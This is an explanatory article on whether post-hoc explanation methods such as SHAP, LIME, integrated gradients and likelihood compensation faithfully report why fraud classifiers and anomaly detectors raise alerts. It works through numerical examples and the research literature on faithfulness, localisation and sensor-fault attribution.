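# Do post-hoc explanations of anomaly and fraud alerts give the model's real reasons?

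## What is an alert explanation, and what would make it faithful?

An alert explanation is an account of why a model flagged a particular case. Banks, online shops, security teams and factories use models to score every case, such as a card payment, a network connection or a part on a production line. When the score passes a chosen threshold, the case becomes an *alert*, and either the system blocks it or a person reviews it. The score alone gives the reviewer little information, so many systems attach an explanation, most often a short list of the features that raised the score, such as the amount, country or time of day.

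The models behind these scores can combine hundreds of inputs in ways nobody can follow by eye. A separate method produces the explanation after the model is trained, so the literature calls it a *post-hoc explanation*. Because the method is separate, the reasons it lists can differ from what drove the score. Whether the list is true of the model is a different question from whether it identifies what is abnormal in the case or helps the person reading it, though the three are easily confused.

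### One payment, from score to screen

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes the fraud checks of a large, unnamed online merchant. Suppose somebody orders a camera there by card. A random forest, a model that combines the outputs of many decision trees, scores the order for fraud risk from 0 to 1000. The merchant automatically approves orders that score under 500, which made up 82.1% of transactions, and automatically declines those above 617, which made up another 3.2%. The camera order scores 560, between those thresholds, so a fraud analyst has to decide.

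The analyst's screen shows the score, the billing and shipping addresses, the items, the browser and device, the location of the IP address (the network address the order came from) and the history of the card or account. It can also show a panel that explains the score. The analyst may approve the order, reject it, or escalate it to a senior colleague, who has more time and may contact the customer. If the analyst approves a fraudulent order, the merchant loses the goods, returns the money and pays a surcharge to the card processor. If the analyst rejects an honest order, the merchant can lose the sale and, in the longer run, the customer.

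The panel's contents vary by vendor. Amazon Fraud Detector, a service from Amazon's cloud division AWS that has taken no new customers since November 2025, gives each variable one impact value, according to AWS's *VariableImpactExplanation*. In an example from AWS (2022), an IP address raised a payment's score more than anything else, so analysts would see it listed under "variables that increased fraud risk" with a high impact value. The payment company Stripe scores payments from 0 to 99. According to Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*, a score of 65 means elevated risk by default and 75 means high risk. Stripe blocks high-risk payments unless the business has changed the settings, and some businesses can send elevated-risk payments to a review queue. Stripe's *Risk insights* lists what a reviewer can then look up, such as whether the cardholder's name matches the email address and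 how often payments linked to that address have succeeded. The model weighs hundreds of factors, so the reviewer starts with only a selection of them.

The threshold is a business decision. Shen and Kurshan (2020), in *Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems*, explain how retail banks trade off missed fraud, needless alerts to honest customers and the number of alerts that staff can work through. If a bank sets the threshold too low, its staff don't have time for every alert and drop some, including real frauds. Banks also apply hand-written rules between the score and the alert. The merchant with the camera order similarly had rules that sent some orders with scores outside the 500 to 617 band to review.

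The question "why did this payment raise an alert?" can have several true answers, and a list of features normally covers only one, the score. If the bank lowered its threshold that morning, the list won't show that. Stripe also alters the reported score for a small subset of payments to measure how well its models perform.

The timing of alert review also depends on the type of payment. *Graph Computing for Financial Crime and Fraud Detection* (2021) notes that card systems approve or decline a payment before processing the alert, whereas the review of a wire transfer can continue until the transaction's deadline. An explanation that arrives after the decision is too late to affect the payment, but it can still help someone choose whether to call the customer or freeze the card.

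### Two kinds of model, three forms of explanation

The random forest above is a *fraud classifier*. It learns from past payments labelled fraudulent or genuine, and its score measures how closely a new payment resembles the fraudulent ones.

An *anomaly detector* learns mostly or entirely from normal data. Tritscher, Krause and Hotho (2023), in *Feature relevance XAI in anomaly detection*, a review of the field, give the reason: normal cases are plentiful and well defined, while known anomalies are few and the next one may look like none of them. The detector gives each case an *anomaly score*, a number that is higher the less the case resembles normal data. Three designs are common:

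- An *isolation forest* cuts up the data at random, one feature at a time, until every case stands alone. Cases that end up alone after only a few cuts get high scores.
- An *autoencoder* is a neural network that compresses each case and then tries to rebuild it, having practised on normal cases. The worse the rebuilt version matches the original, the higher the score.
- A *density model* estimates how thickly normal cases lie around a given point. A case in a sparse region gets a high score.

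*Revisiting Energy-based Tabular Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes each of these detectors as turning a different notion of "unusualness" into a number. All three may flag the same payment, but one because of its amount and another because of a rare pairing of country and device, so a list of reasons that is true of the isolation forest can be false of the autoencoder. None of the three measures fraud itself, and a very unusual payment can be legitimate.

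Explanations of both kinds of model come in three main forms. A *feature attribution* gives each input feature a number for its share of the output. SHAP, the best-known method, computes these shares with a rule from game theory. A *counterfactual explanation* is a changed version of the case that would not have raised the alert, such as the same order with a domestic delivery address. *Surrogate rules* are simple if-then rules fitted to imitate the detector's decisions, such as "if the amount exceeds 900 and the account is under two days old, flag".

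Tritscher and colleagues describe attributions as the most used form of explanation in anomaly detection. But *PUPAE* (2024), which proposes explanations for anomalies in time series, says it is unclear what format an explanation should take. It argues for counterfactuals because experts in industry, science and medicine already describe anomalies that way.

### What "faithful" means

An explanation is *faithful* to the extent that it accurately represents what drove this model's output for this case. This definition is close to the wording in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026), but it doesn't settle what a list of features claims. A reader may take the list to mean that the alert depended on these features, or that these features would have been enough to cause it. Suppose a foreign IP address and a foreign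 phone number would each have raised the alert alone. A list with only the IP address correctly identifies a feature that was enough to raise the alert, but the alert didn't depend on that feature, because the phone number would have raised it anyway. Different measures of faithfulness use different readings, so they can give conflicting results for the same explanation.

Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, point out that an explanation approximates the model and so loses information. Someone who looks hard enough will therefore always find inputs where the explanation and the model disagree. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which models and which inputs, than whether it passes or fails.

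An explanation can be faithful to the model and still give no evidence of fraud. In an invented example, a furniture shop takes a telephone order for a sofa. The clerk does not ask for the customer's date of birth, so the order system fills in 1 January 1900. The shop's anomaly detector was trained on online orders, which almost never come from customers listed as over 120 years old, so the payment scores far above the threshold. The explanation lists "customer age" first. This is faithful, because changing the date to 1980, and nothing else, removes the alert. Yet the date is only a placeholder, the customer has bought from the shop for years, and the sofa is going to the billing address.

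In a second case, the caller is a thief with a stolen card number, and the sofa is going to a freight forwarder's warehouse three states away. The clerk again leaves the date of birth empty, and the score again comes almost entirely from that field. This time the explanation lists the delivery address, correctly identifying what is wrong with the payment. An experienced investigator would find it convincing, and an analyst who read it would probably reject the order, which is the right decision. But the explanation is false as an account of the model, because the address hardly affected the score.

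*Localisation* means finding which features of a case are abnormal, whether or not the model relied on them. Naming the address does this for the thief's order. The 1900 date is also abnormal, so a method that lists it has localised something, even though the date is an error in the record and gives no information about the buyer. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) similarly separates two notions of a correct explanation: the features responsible for the outcome in the world, and the features that influenced the model, including spurious ones. When an explanation disagrees with what experts marked as abnormal, the explainer may have failed, or it may be right and the model may have relied on the wrong features. Tritscher and colleagues chose strong detectors for their comparisons for this reason.

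Some methods are designed for localisation. COIN, which Tritscher and colleagues review, finds the features that separate a flagged case from the normal cases nearest to it, without using the detector. *PARs* (2023) likewise builds its rules from data alone, to tell users which feature is abnormal and why. Such methods may serve an investigator well, but they would produce the same list for a payment whichever detector had flagged it, so any match with a particular model's reasons would be a coincidence.

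*Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to people, and Jacovi and Goldberg warn that researchers often conflate it with faithfulness. The terms are also used inconsistently. *Deciding Without Pointing* (Lee, 2026), a study of a model that inspects factory products, uses "plausibility" for agreement with the marked defects, which it keeps strictly apart from faithfulness, but it mentions another evaluation that calls much the same thing "faithfulness". *Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection* (Elrashid, Deschênes and colleagues, 2026) uses sound recordings of a wood planer and scores each explanation twice, once against the intervals that experts marked as anomalous and once against the detector's response when the highlighted stretches are replaced. Readers therefore have to check what each study compared, as well as what it called the result.

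*Usefulness*, finally, is whether people do their work better with the explanation than without it. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains a text model by highlighting random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the output when the highlights look sensible, and their decisions improve, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the model reached its output. Conversely, an accurate attribution over three hundred engineered variables with names like "cnt_dev_7d_norm" may be of no use to an analyst with a queue to clear.

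### Who needs which

The analyst has to judge the payment, not the model, so localisation and usefulness come first, but faithfulness still matters. In the honest sofa order, an analyst who sees "customer age: 126" recognises a placeholder and disregards the score. In the thief's order, the unfaithful explanation leads the analyst to count the delivery address twice, once from the transaction details and again as apparent independent confirmation from the model. The analyst still makes the right decision this time. On the next honest order to a warehouse with a missing date of birth, the same false confirmation leads the analyst to turn away a good customer.

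A customer whose payment the shop has blocked wants to know what to correct. If the regular buyer in the first story were told that the address was the problem, they would offer another one and be blocked again, whereas a buyer told about the date of birth could fix it in a minute. In practice, the shop may have little to pass on. Stripe's example message to the seller for a blocked high-risk payment reads "Stripe blocked this charge as too risky." Lending rules are stricter. US lenders who refuse credit must state the principal reasons, and the official interpretation of the rule, which Shanklin and colleagues examine, requires that these "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", so an explanation that merely sounds sensible would not meet the standard.

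An explanation that shows the detector relying on an artefact is valuable to the developer because it leads to the broken form field. Real detectors do rely on such artefacts. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) reports a detector that responded more to the watermark in the corner of horse photographs than to the horses. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) found an industrial inspection model that relied partly on fine-grained image detail unrelated to any defect. It began to miss defects when a cleaner resizing method removed that detail. An explainer that highlighted the horse or the defect would have hidden both problems.

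Auditors depend on faithfulness more than anyone, because they are trying to find out what the model uses. Shanklin and colleagues give the example of a lender that discloses an innocuous reason for a refusal actually based on a protected characteristic. Jacovi and Goldberg, writing about a judge who relies on a model's prediction of reoffending, think that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome. An auditor can't detect such an explanation by checking whether it makes sense. Jacovi and Goldberg note that people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation's faithfulness would not have needed the explanation.

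## How does SHAP divide an anomaly score among features?

SHAP's feature attributions add up to the model's score minus a starting value. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced the method in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It uses the Shapley value, a game-theory rule for sharing a joint gain among players. Somebody must first decide what the score would be if only some of the features were available, and that decision affects the result more than any other part of the method.

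### The Shapley formula

Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain the idea with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. To find one employee's share, compare the profit of some group of colleagues with and without her, repeat this for every possible group, and take a weighted average of the differences. In SHAP the features are the employees and the model's score is the profit:

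> φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i.

- φᵢ is the attribution of feature i.
- v(S) is the score when only the features in S are available.
- v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) is the change in the score when feature i joins them.
- The fraction is a weight, in which n is the number of features and |S| the number in S. It equals the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

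Because of the weight, the formula is equivalent to revealing the features one at a time, crediting each with the change in score when it appears, and averaging each feature's credit over all possible orders.

The attributions always add up to the full score minus v(∅), the score with no features available. This property is called *additivity*. A feature that never changes v gets zero, and two features that always change v equally get equal attributions. Game theorists have proved that, for a given v, only the Shapley value has these and a few similar properties.

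The Shapley formula adds information beyond each feature's own score only where features interact. Fang and Blum (2026) prove in *Statistical Analysis of using the Shapley Value for Sensor Anomaly Localization* that, for statistically independent sensors and an ideal score, a sensor's Shapley value is a constant times the score computed from that sensor alone. When sensors are correlated, the Shapley value can locate a fault better or worse than that simpler score.

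### One alert, several divisions

Most models need a value in every field, so an explainer has to replace each feature it leaves out with another value, and v(S) depends on the value chosen.

A hypothetical machine has two thermometers side by side. They normally agree, so the detector scores each pair of readings as (x₁ − x₂)². When the first reads 5 and the second reads 1, the score is 16, which raises an alert.

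Suppose the explainer replaces any absent reading with 0. With both absent, the detector receives (0, 0) and the score is 0. With only the first reading present, it receives (5, 0) and the score is 25. With only the second, it receives (0, 1) and the score is 1. If the first reading is added before the second, the score rises from 0 to 25 and then falls to 16, so the first thermometer gets +25 and the second gets −9. In the other order, the score rises from 0 to 1 and then to 16, so the second gets +1 and the first gets +15. Averaged over the two orders, the first thermometer gets 20 and the second gets −4.

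The second thermometer gets −4 because SHAP compares its reading of 1 with the reference value of 0. A reading of 1 is closer to the first thermometer's 5 than 0 is, so it mostly lowers the score. The artificial pair (5, 0) scores higher than the alert.

Other ways of filling in the absent reading give other divisions:

| Absent readings replaced by | v, first only | v, second only | First thermometer | Second thermometer |
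|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (0, 0) | 25 | 1 | 20 | −4 |
| Reference (5, 5) | 0 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Reference (1, 1) | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Average over data, half (0, 0) and half (5, 5) | 12.5 | 8.5 | 10 | 6 |
| Whatever normally goes with the available reading | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Whatever makes the score lowest | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

Every row adds up to 16, so additivity doesn't settle which is right. The detector doesn't either, because it gives (0, 0), (5, 5) and (1, 1) the same score of 0. Each row is correct for a different comparison. Compared with a machine at 5 degrees, the second reading is what went wrong, and compared with a machine at 1 degree, it is the first. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, conclude that the different versions give very different results, "rendering the uniqueness result meaningless". The theorem still holds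 once somebody has fixed v, but it doesn't help them choose v.

### Choosing what stands in for an absent feature

Fixed reference values are the simplest choice, but the attributions then depend on how the data is coded. Chen and colleagues give the example of a linear model that uses height, weight and gender, with zeros as the reference. A man's gender gets an attribution of 0 if men are coded 0 and −10 if men are coded 1, although the two models make identical predictions. Average values are no better as a reference for a field like gender, because the average falls between the two codes and matches nobody in the data.

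Many explainers instead draw the absent values from a set of real cases, the *background*, and average the resulting scores. Researchers call this the marginal or interventional version. Chen and colleagues note that its attributions equal the average of those found by using each background case as a fixed reference. The fourth row of the table comes from the first two in this way. More generally, if the two thermometers agree in every background case and their average reading is m, the first thermometer gets 20 − 4m. If the background average rises from 1 degree to 4, the first thermometer's share falls from 16 to 4, although neither the alert nor the detector has changed.

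One remedy is to choose the background separately for each alert. *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) does this for unusual electricity use, choosing background cases that closely resemble the anomaly. In the thermometer example, the normal pair nearest to (5, 1) is (3, 3), and using it as the background gives each thermometer an attribution of 8.

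Averaging over a background ignores any link between the available features and the absent ones, so it can combine a customer aged 19 with an account that has been open for 30 years. This combination is an *off-distribution input*, meaning it is unlike anything in the real data. *shapr* (2025), which describes software for computing Shapley values, warns that the model's output for such inputs has little practical relevance.

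Conditional expectations avoid these combinations. The explainer fills in only values that normally occur with the available ones, so if the first thermometer reads 5, the second gets 5 too. Lundberg and Lee originally defined SHAP this way, then suggested treating the features as independent to make the calculation practical, which gives the marginal version. Conditional expectations are hard to compute because the conditional distribution is usually unknown. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) approximates it with large models pretrained on tables of data.

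A worse problem for faithfulness is that conditional expectations can give credit to features that the model never uses. Sundararajan and Najmi construct a model that squares a feature y and ignores a feature x. In nearly all the data x is 1 and y is 1 or 2, but in one rare case both are 5. The score for that case is 25, against an average of about 2.5. The attributions divide this difference equally between x and y, so x gets about 11.25 because its value identifies the rare case.

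Rare values also make the conditional version hard to estimate. If no other case in the data shares any of the alert's exact values, a simple estimate from matching cases uses only the alert itself, and every feature gets the same attribution regardless of the model. The two thermometers would again get 8 each, even if the detector ignored the second one and gave a score of 16 when the first read 5. Smoothing the data helps, but Sundararajan and Najmi found no clear rule for how much to smooth. Alerts are more prone to this problem than ordinary predictions because detectors pick out cases with rare values.

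Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, repeat the common summary that marginal attributions are "true to the model" and conditional ones are "true to the data". An auditor who wants to know what the model used should therefore prefer marginal attributions, but these depend partly on the model's output for cases that could never occur.

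### A rule made for anomaly scores

Takeishi and Kawahara (2020), in *On Anomaly Interpretation via Shapley Values*, think that neither a fixed reference nor conditional distributions suit anomalies. A good reference depends on the case and on which features are absent. Estimating conditional distributions is unrealistic around a point that lies outside the normal data. They instead define v(S) as the lowest score the detector gives near the alert when the features in S keep their values and the rest may change.

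The rule can be read as a test of whether the features in S are enough to make the case anomalous, which they are if the score stays high however the absent features change. Neither thermometer passes that test on its own, because the other could always have matched it. The whole 16 therefore comes from the combination, and the formula splits it equally between the two readings.

Searching for the minimum at every set S would take too long, so Takeishi and Kawahara add a small penalty for moving absent features away from the alert's values and accept a local minimum. They also run the search only for the empty set and each single feature, then average those solutions to fill in the larger sets. These shortcuts make the method practical for up to a few hundred features, but they change the answer. With their usual penalty setting of 0.01, the thermometers get about 9.9 and 6.1 instead of 8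 and 8, mainly because the averaging replaces an absent second reading with about 3.1, when a value near 5 would give the lowest score.

The rule also depends on the detector scoring unfamiliar cases sensibly. If an impossible combination of feature values happens to get a low anomaly score, the search may select it as a normal case.

### KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP

The formula requires v for every set of features. Ten features form 1,024 sets, and thirty form more than a billion. *KernelSHAP*, which Lundberg and Lee proposed, uses a sample of them. For each sampled set, it keeps the alert's values for the features in the set, fills in the others from the background, and records the model's average score. It then fits a weighted linear regression that predicts this average from the presence or absence of each feature. The regression coefficients estimate the Shapley values.

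Sets with very few or nearly all of the features get the largest weights. With ten features, a set containing one feature has 70 times the weight of a set containing five. KernelSHAP needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so it works with any detector.

KernelSHAP's default settings also affect what an analyst sees. According to the SHAP library's documentation, KernelSHAP evaluates 2n + 2,048 samples per explanation, where n is the number of features, or 2,108 samples for thirty features. Since version 0.47 it also keeps only ten features by default, so on a fraud model with 300 variables, at least 290 would show no effect, whether or not the model used them.

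*TreeSHAP* avoids sampling, but it works only for decision trees and models built from them, such as random forests. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) describes how the method tracks all the sets through a tree at once, so the work no longer doubles with each added feature. It is still slower than simpler methods. In a case study on cloud computing jobs, TreeSHAP took 3.44 seconds per case, while a method that considers only one ordering of the features took 0.058 seconds (Sharma, Mirzan and colleagues, *Evaluating Tree Explanation Methods for Anomaly Reasoning*, 2020).

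TreeSHAP's results are exact, but only for a particular v. The SHAP documentation describes two versions of v. If the user supplies a background, TreeSHAP uses the marginal version by default. Otherwise, it uses the *path-dependent* version, which follows the branch the case would take when a split uses an available feature. When a split uses an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights them by how many training cases went each way.

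The path-dependent version has a serious flaw, which is that it can divide the same score differently for two models whose outputs are always identical. In an invented example, two trees flag a payment, with an output of 1, only if both the IP address and the phone number are foreign. One tree splits on the IP address first, and the other on the phone number. Of 100 training payments, 10 have both, 10 have only a foreign IP address, 10 have only a foreign phone number and 70 have neither. For a flagged payment, path-dependent TreeSHAP gives the IP address 0.6 and the phone number 0.3 in the first tree, and the reverse in the second.

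This happens because the order of the splits decides how the method treats an absent feature. In the first tree, if only the IP address is available, the method uses the share of payments with a foreign IP address that also have a foreign phone number, which is half. If only the phone number is available, it uses the share of all payments that have a foreign IP address, which is a fifth. The first share is conditional and the second is marginal, so the result mixes the two. Using marginal shares in both cases would give both features 0.45 in either tree.

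Filom and colleagues, who work at the US card company Discover, found the same kind of reversal in two trees that compute the same function. They also show that path-dependent values don't converge to either the marginal or the conditional version as data increases. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) gives an example in which the same feature gets a positive attribution in one tree and a negative one in an equivalent tree. Because path-dependent values can change when the model's behaviour doesn't, they are a poor basis for claims about what drove an alert, unless the auditor wants to know how the developers built the tree.

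Users also need to know which output SHAP is dividing. For XGBoost classifiers, TreeSHAP explains the log-odds by default, so the attributions don't add up to the fraud probability. A bank that converts that probability into a score from 0 to 1000 adds another step between the attributions and the score.

Computing exact SHAP values isn't always feasible. In *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) prove that the fixed-reference and marginal versions can be computed efficiently for tree ensembles with numerical outputs. The conditional version, calculated from a finite dataset, is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows. They also show that for neural networks, even the fixed-reference version is hard in general. An autoencoder is a neural network, so its SHAP values are usually estimates.

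### Explaining an autoencoder's mistakes

An autoencoder's anomaly score is usually the sum of the squared differences between each feature's original and reconstructed values, so it is already divided among the features. These differences show which features the network reconstructed badly, but not why it produced different values. In *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP*, Antwarg, Miller and colleagues (2019) use KernelSHAP to explain why. They select the features with the largest errors, enough to cover 80% of the total error in their display, and explain each reconstructed value separately in terms of the other features.

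In an example from Antwarg and colleagues, an autoencoder used to detect drug abuse flags a large prescription of painkillers for a healthy 30-year-old who was recently in a car accident. The recorded amount is 1, but the autoencoder rebuilds it as 0.01. The patient's age, the lack of any disease and a previous prescription only five days earlier all push the rebuilt amount down, away from the real value. They call these features "contributing". The accident pushes the rebuilt amount up, towards the real value, so it is "offsetting" and may be a sign that the prescription is legitimate.

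These SHAP values add up to the rebuilt amount minus its average over the background, not to the anomaly score, so the feature with the largest value isn't necessarily the one that contributed most to the score. Antwarg and colleagues also tried adding a layer to the network to sum the errors, then running KernelSHAP on the total. In most cases the top features were those with the largest errors. They preferred the first method because it also links each badly rebuilt feature to the features that influenced its rebuilt value.

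To check it, they built simple autoencoders by hand for data in which one feature, X₅, should equal X₁ + X₂, and broke the relation in some records. The reconstruction error appears at X₅ if the network rebuilds X₅ from the other two features, and at X₁ if it rebuilds X₁ as X₅ − X₂. In both cases the correct explanation contains all three features. The explanations had the expected set of features for all but seven of 5,000 anomalies. Those seven were each missing one feature, and using a larger background dataset corrected them. The check covered only which features appeared, so the sizes of the attributions could still have been wrong.

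### LIME and integrated gradients

*LIME* makes altered copies of the case, runs them through the model and fits a simpler model, usually a linear one, to the results. It gives more weight to copies closer to the original. The simpler model's coefficients are the attributions. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME sets its weights by rule of thumb, so the attributions need not add up to the score.

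Near (5, 1), a linear fit to the thermometers' score has slopes of 8 and −8. Raising the first reading by one degree adds roughly 8 to the score, and raising the second by the same amount subtracts roughly 8. The second reading's number is negative here but positive in the table's last row because the slopes are rates of change.

*Integrated gradients* also uses slopes, but it averages them along a straight line from a reference r to the case x. Each feature's attribution is the score's average slope in that feature times (xᵢ − rᵢ). With (0, 0) as the reference, the thermometers get 20 and −4, the same as in the Shapley calculation with that reference. The two methods can differ on other scores. Integrated gradients doesn't work on decision trees, because they lack usable slopes, and the user still has to choose the reference.

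### Which errors more computing can fix

Chen and colleagues sort 24 algorithms for Shapley attributions by how they remove features, which fixes v, and separately by how they then estimate the values. Only the estimation produces sampling error. Running KernelSHAP again on the same alert reveals some of this error, because a different sample of feature sets gives slightly different values. Taking more samples brings the runs closer together. *Explainable AI for Trees* estimated that getting precise values by sampling would have taken almost two days of processor time for its experiments on one kidney disease dataset with 333 features. TreeSHAP's values did not vary between runs.

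A small background causes a second kind of error, as in the seven cases above. Filom and colleagues note that the average square of this error is typically inversely proportional to the size of the background. Repeated runs with the same background won't reveal the error, so an auditor has to draw a new background.

More computing doesn't change the choice of v. With (0, 0) as the reference, a million samples would still give the thermometers 20 and −4. Path-dependent TreeSHAP also returns the same list every time, even for a tree whose twin would produce the opposite ranking. Takeishi and Kawahara found large differences between reference rules on the same detector, so the choice matters outside toy examples too.

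## Do attributions say why a case is abnormal?

An attribution divides a number among features. The alert's reviewer usually wants to know which part of the case is abnormal, and a correct division may not show this. The problem is clearest in alerts from buildings and factories, where the detector compares a measurement with a prediction or compares two sensors that normally agree.

### When the alert is a gap between prediction and measurement

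Suppose a building's software predicts electricity use from inputs such as temperature and humidity, and raises an alert when the meter reading is far from the prediction. Idé and Abe (2023), in *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution*, prove that LIME, Shapley values and integrated gradients are "deviation-agnostic" in this setting, meaning that they give the same attributions whatever the meter reads.

The proof has three premises: the number to explain is the signed gap, f(x) − y; only the inputs x receive a share of it; and all three methods work from how it changes when the inputs change. Subtracting y shifts every value of f(x) by the same amount, so it doesn't affect those changes. In the Shapley formula, y appears in both v(S ∪ {i}) and v(S) and cancels. Integrated gradients gives the same result with or without y because f(x) − y has the same slopes as f(x). In LIME, subtracting y shifts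 the intercept of the fitted line, which isn't part of the attribution.

Suppose a model predicts a meter reading using f(x) = 2x₁ + x₂, with both inputs at 1 and a reference value of 0 for each. The prediction is 3, and the attributions are 2 and 1. If the meter reads 30, the prediction is wrong by 27. If it reads 3, the prediction is exactly right and there is no error to explain, but the attributions are still 2 and 1. The attributions faithfully explain the prediction, but not the difference between the prediction and the reading, which triggers the alert.

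The result is narrower than it sounds, because an alert normally depends on the size of the gap and not on its sign. Idé and Abe themselves flag cases with a score based on the squared gap, though their theorems and comparisons apply the rival methods to the signed one. If SHAP explains (f(x) − y)² instead, with y held at the meter reading, the deviation does register:

| Meter reading y | Squared gap at the reference | Squared gap for this case | x₁ | x₂ |
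|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 0 | −6 | −3 |
| 30 | 900 | 729 | −114 | −57 |

This is only a partial improvement. The attributions are negative because the reference inputs predict 0, which is even further from the meter reading than 3 is. Both inputs therefore appear to have made the case more normal, even when the gap is 27. The ranking is also the same in both rows, because for a linear model with one fixed reference, a different y multiplies every attribution by the same factor. The ranking can change if the model is nonlinear or if SHAP averages over a background.

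The software could also treat the meter reading as a third feature with a reference of 0. At y = 30 the attributions would then be −54, −27 and 810, and at y = 3 all three would be 0. These attributions are more sensible, but the building manager would learn from them only that the meter reading does not match the prediction, which the manager already knew from the alert.

The theorem doesn't apply to a fraud classifier or an isolation forest, because these score the case itself and there is no separate measurement to cancel out.

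### Likelihood compensation

Idé and Abe's alternative is *likelihood compensation*, which Idé, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Anomaly Attribution with Likelihood Compensation*. It looks for the small correction to the inputs that would best bring the prediction into line with the measurement, and uses the correction to each input as its attribution. For a single case, it minimises

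> (y − f(x + δ))² / 2σ² + (λ/2) × Σδᵢ² + ν × Σ|δᵢ|

Here δᵢ is the correction to input i, and σ² is the typical squared prediction error. The other two terms are penalties that keep the corrections small, and the last one also tends to set many of them to exactly zero.

In the example with y = 30, a very weak squared penalty alone gives corrections of 10.8 for x₁ and 5.4 for x₂. Both are 0 at y = 3, and they are −10.8 and −5.4 at y = −24, so the corrections reflect both the size and the direction of the gap. But at y = 30, a very weak penalty on absolute size gives 13.5 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. The user's choice of penalty therefore affects the answer, much as the choice of v does in SHAP. Idé and Abe say that users have to tune ν by hand to suit the application.

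The basic idea behind likelihood compensation predates the method. *ABIGX* (2023), a paper on explaining industrial faults, describes fault reconstruction, an established technique that finds the adjustment that returns a fault index to normal. Likelihood compensation lets someone do a similar search when they can query the prediction model but can't see inside it or obtain its training data.

Idé and Abe tested the methods on two artificial cases with identical inputs and observed values of +1 and −1. Only likelihood compensation gave the two cases different attributions. They also examined a district in California housing data whose house prices did not fit its other characteristics. Its average household was unusually large, but likelihood compensation, SHAP and the other methods that query the model gave household size almost no weight, because it hardly affects the predicted price. Likelihood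 compensation gave the largest correction to income, which was too low for a district with such prices. Comparing each feature with its average would have picked out household size as well, so a feature can be abnormal and still have little to do with the alert.

In practice, the methods often select the same features. Idé and Abe took the five most anomalous cases in each of three datasets and compared the top quarter of features from each method. On average, Shapley values shared 67% to 80% of these with likelihood compensation, and LIME shared 80% to 100%. The methods disagreed more about signs. On the California data, LIME's signs were consistent with likelihood compensation's for only 48% of features. These figures measure agreement between methods, not accuracy, since nobody knew the true causes. They suggest that being deviation-agnostic distorts the direction and size of an attribution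 more than the list of top features.

Likelihood compensation also assumes that the fault lies in the inputs. If the electricity meter is broken, the method will still propose corrections to the temperature and humidity. Idé and Abe accept that when the error in y is well beyond the expected noise, the attribution problem is not well defined for any method.

### When one of two linked sensors fails

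In *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization*, Blum, Fang and Freytag (2025) study a detector that scores sensor readings directly. Its score is the negative logarithm of the readings' probability density in normal operation, so rarer readings score higher. Blum et al. define v(S) as the score of only the readings in the set S.

If the sensors are independent, each reading's Shapley value is its own score, much as Fang and Blum later found for a different score. A Shapley test then makes the same decisions as a single-sensor test, which compares one reading's own score with a threshold and needs much less computation.

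A Shapley test can flag a healthy sensor as faulty when its readings are correlated with those of a faulty one. Blum and colleagues simulated two sensors with a correlation of 0.8 and added a constant error to the second one only. As the error grew, the probability that the Shapley test flagged the healthy first sensor approached one. The single-sensor test was unaffected because it doesn't use the second sensor's reading.

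To see why, suppose the two sensors have a correlation of 0.9, and each is scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Without constants, the score is x²/2 for a single reading x and (x₁² − 1.8x₁x₂ + x₂²) / 0.38 for a pair. The first sensor reads 0, its average, and the faulty second sensor reads 3.

- The first reading alone scores 0.
- The second reading alone scores 4.5.
- The two together score 23.7, because sensors this closely linked almost never differ by so much.

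The healthy sensor's reading contributes nothing when added first and 19.2 when added second, so its Shapley value is 9.6. The faulty reading gets the remaining 14.1. If the faulty reading doubles to 6, the healthy reading's Shapley value quadruples to about 38, although the reading itself is still 0. As the fault grows, that value will eventually exceed any fixed threshold.

However, the faulty sensor still has the larger share. With two sensors, the difference between their Shapley values always equals the difference between their separate scores, here 4.5. An analyst with a ranked list would check the faulty sensor first, but a system that tests each sensor against a threshold might report both.

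The finding also comes from a simulation of one set-up, not a general theorem, and Fang and Blum call it "a single numerical result". In their own analysis, the score also uses knowledge of what faulty data looks like, and only the first sensor can fail. For constant errors and correlations close to 1 or −1, they prove that the Shapley test performs better than the single-sensor test if the correlation is positive and worse if it is negative.

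Engineers call a similar problem in other methods "smearing". In an example from *Structured Sparsity Modeling for Improved Multivariate Statistical Analysis based Fault Isolation* (2020), a conventional method identified three faulty variables but also assigned substantial contributions to three healthy ones.

### Is the healthy sensor's share wrong?

The 9.6 is defensible as an account of the detector, which reacts to disagreement between the sensors and so depends on both readings. If the first reading changed from 0 to 3, the score would fall from 23.7 to 4.7. For this detector, v(S) also equals the lowest score the pair can reach when the absent reading is free to change, which is Takeishi and Kawahara's rule without its penalty. The attribution is therefore faithful to the joint score, but that score is poor at locating the abnormal reading.

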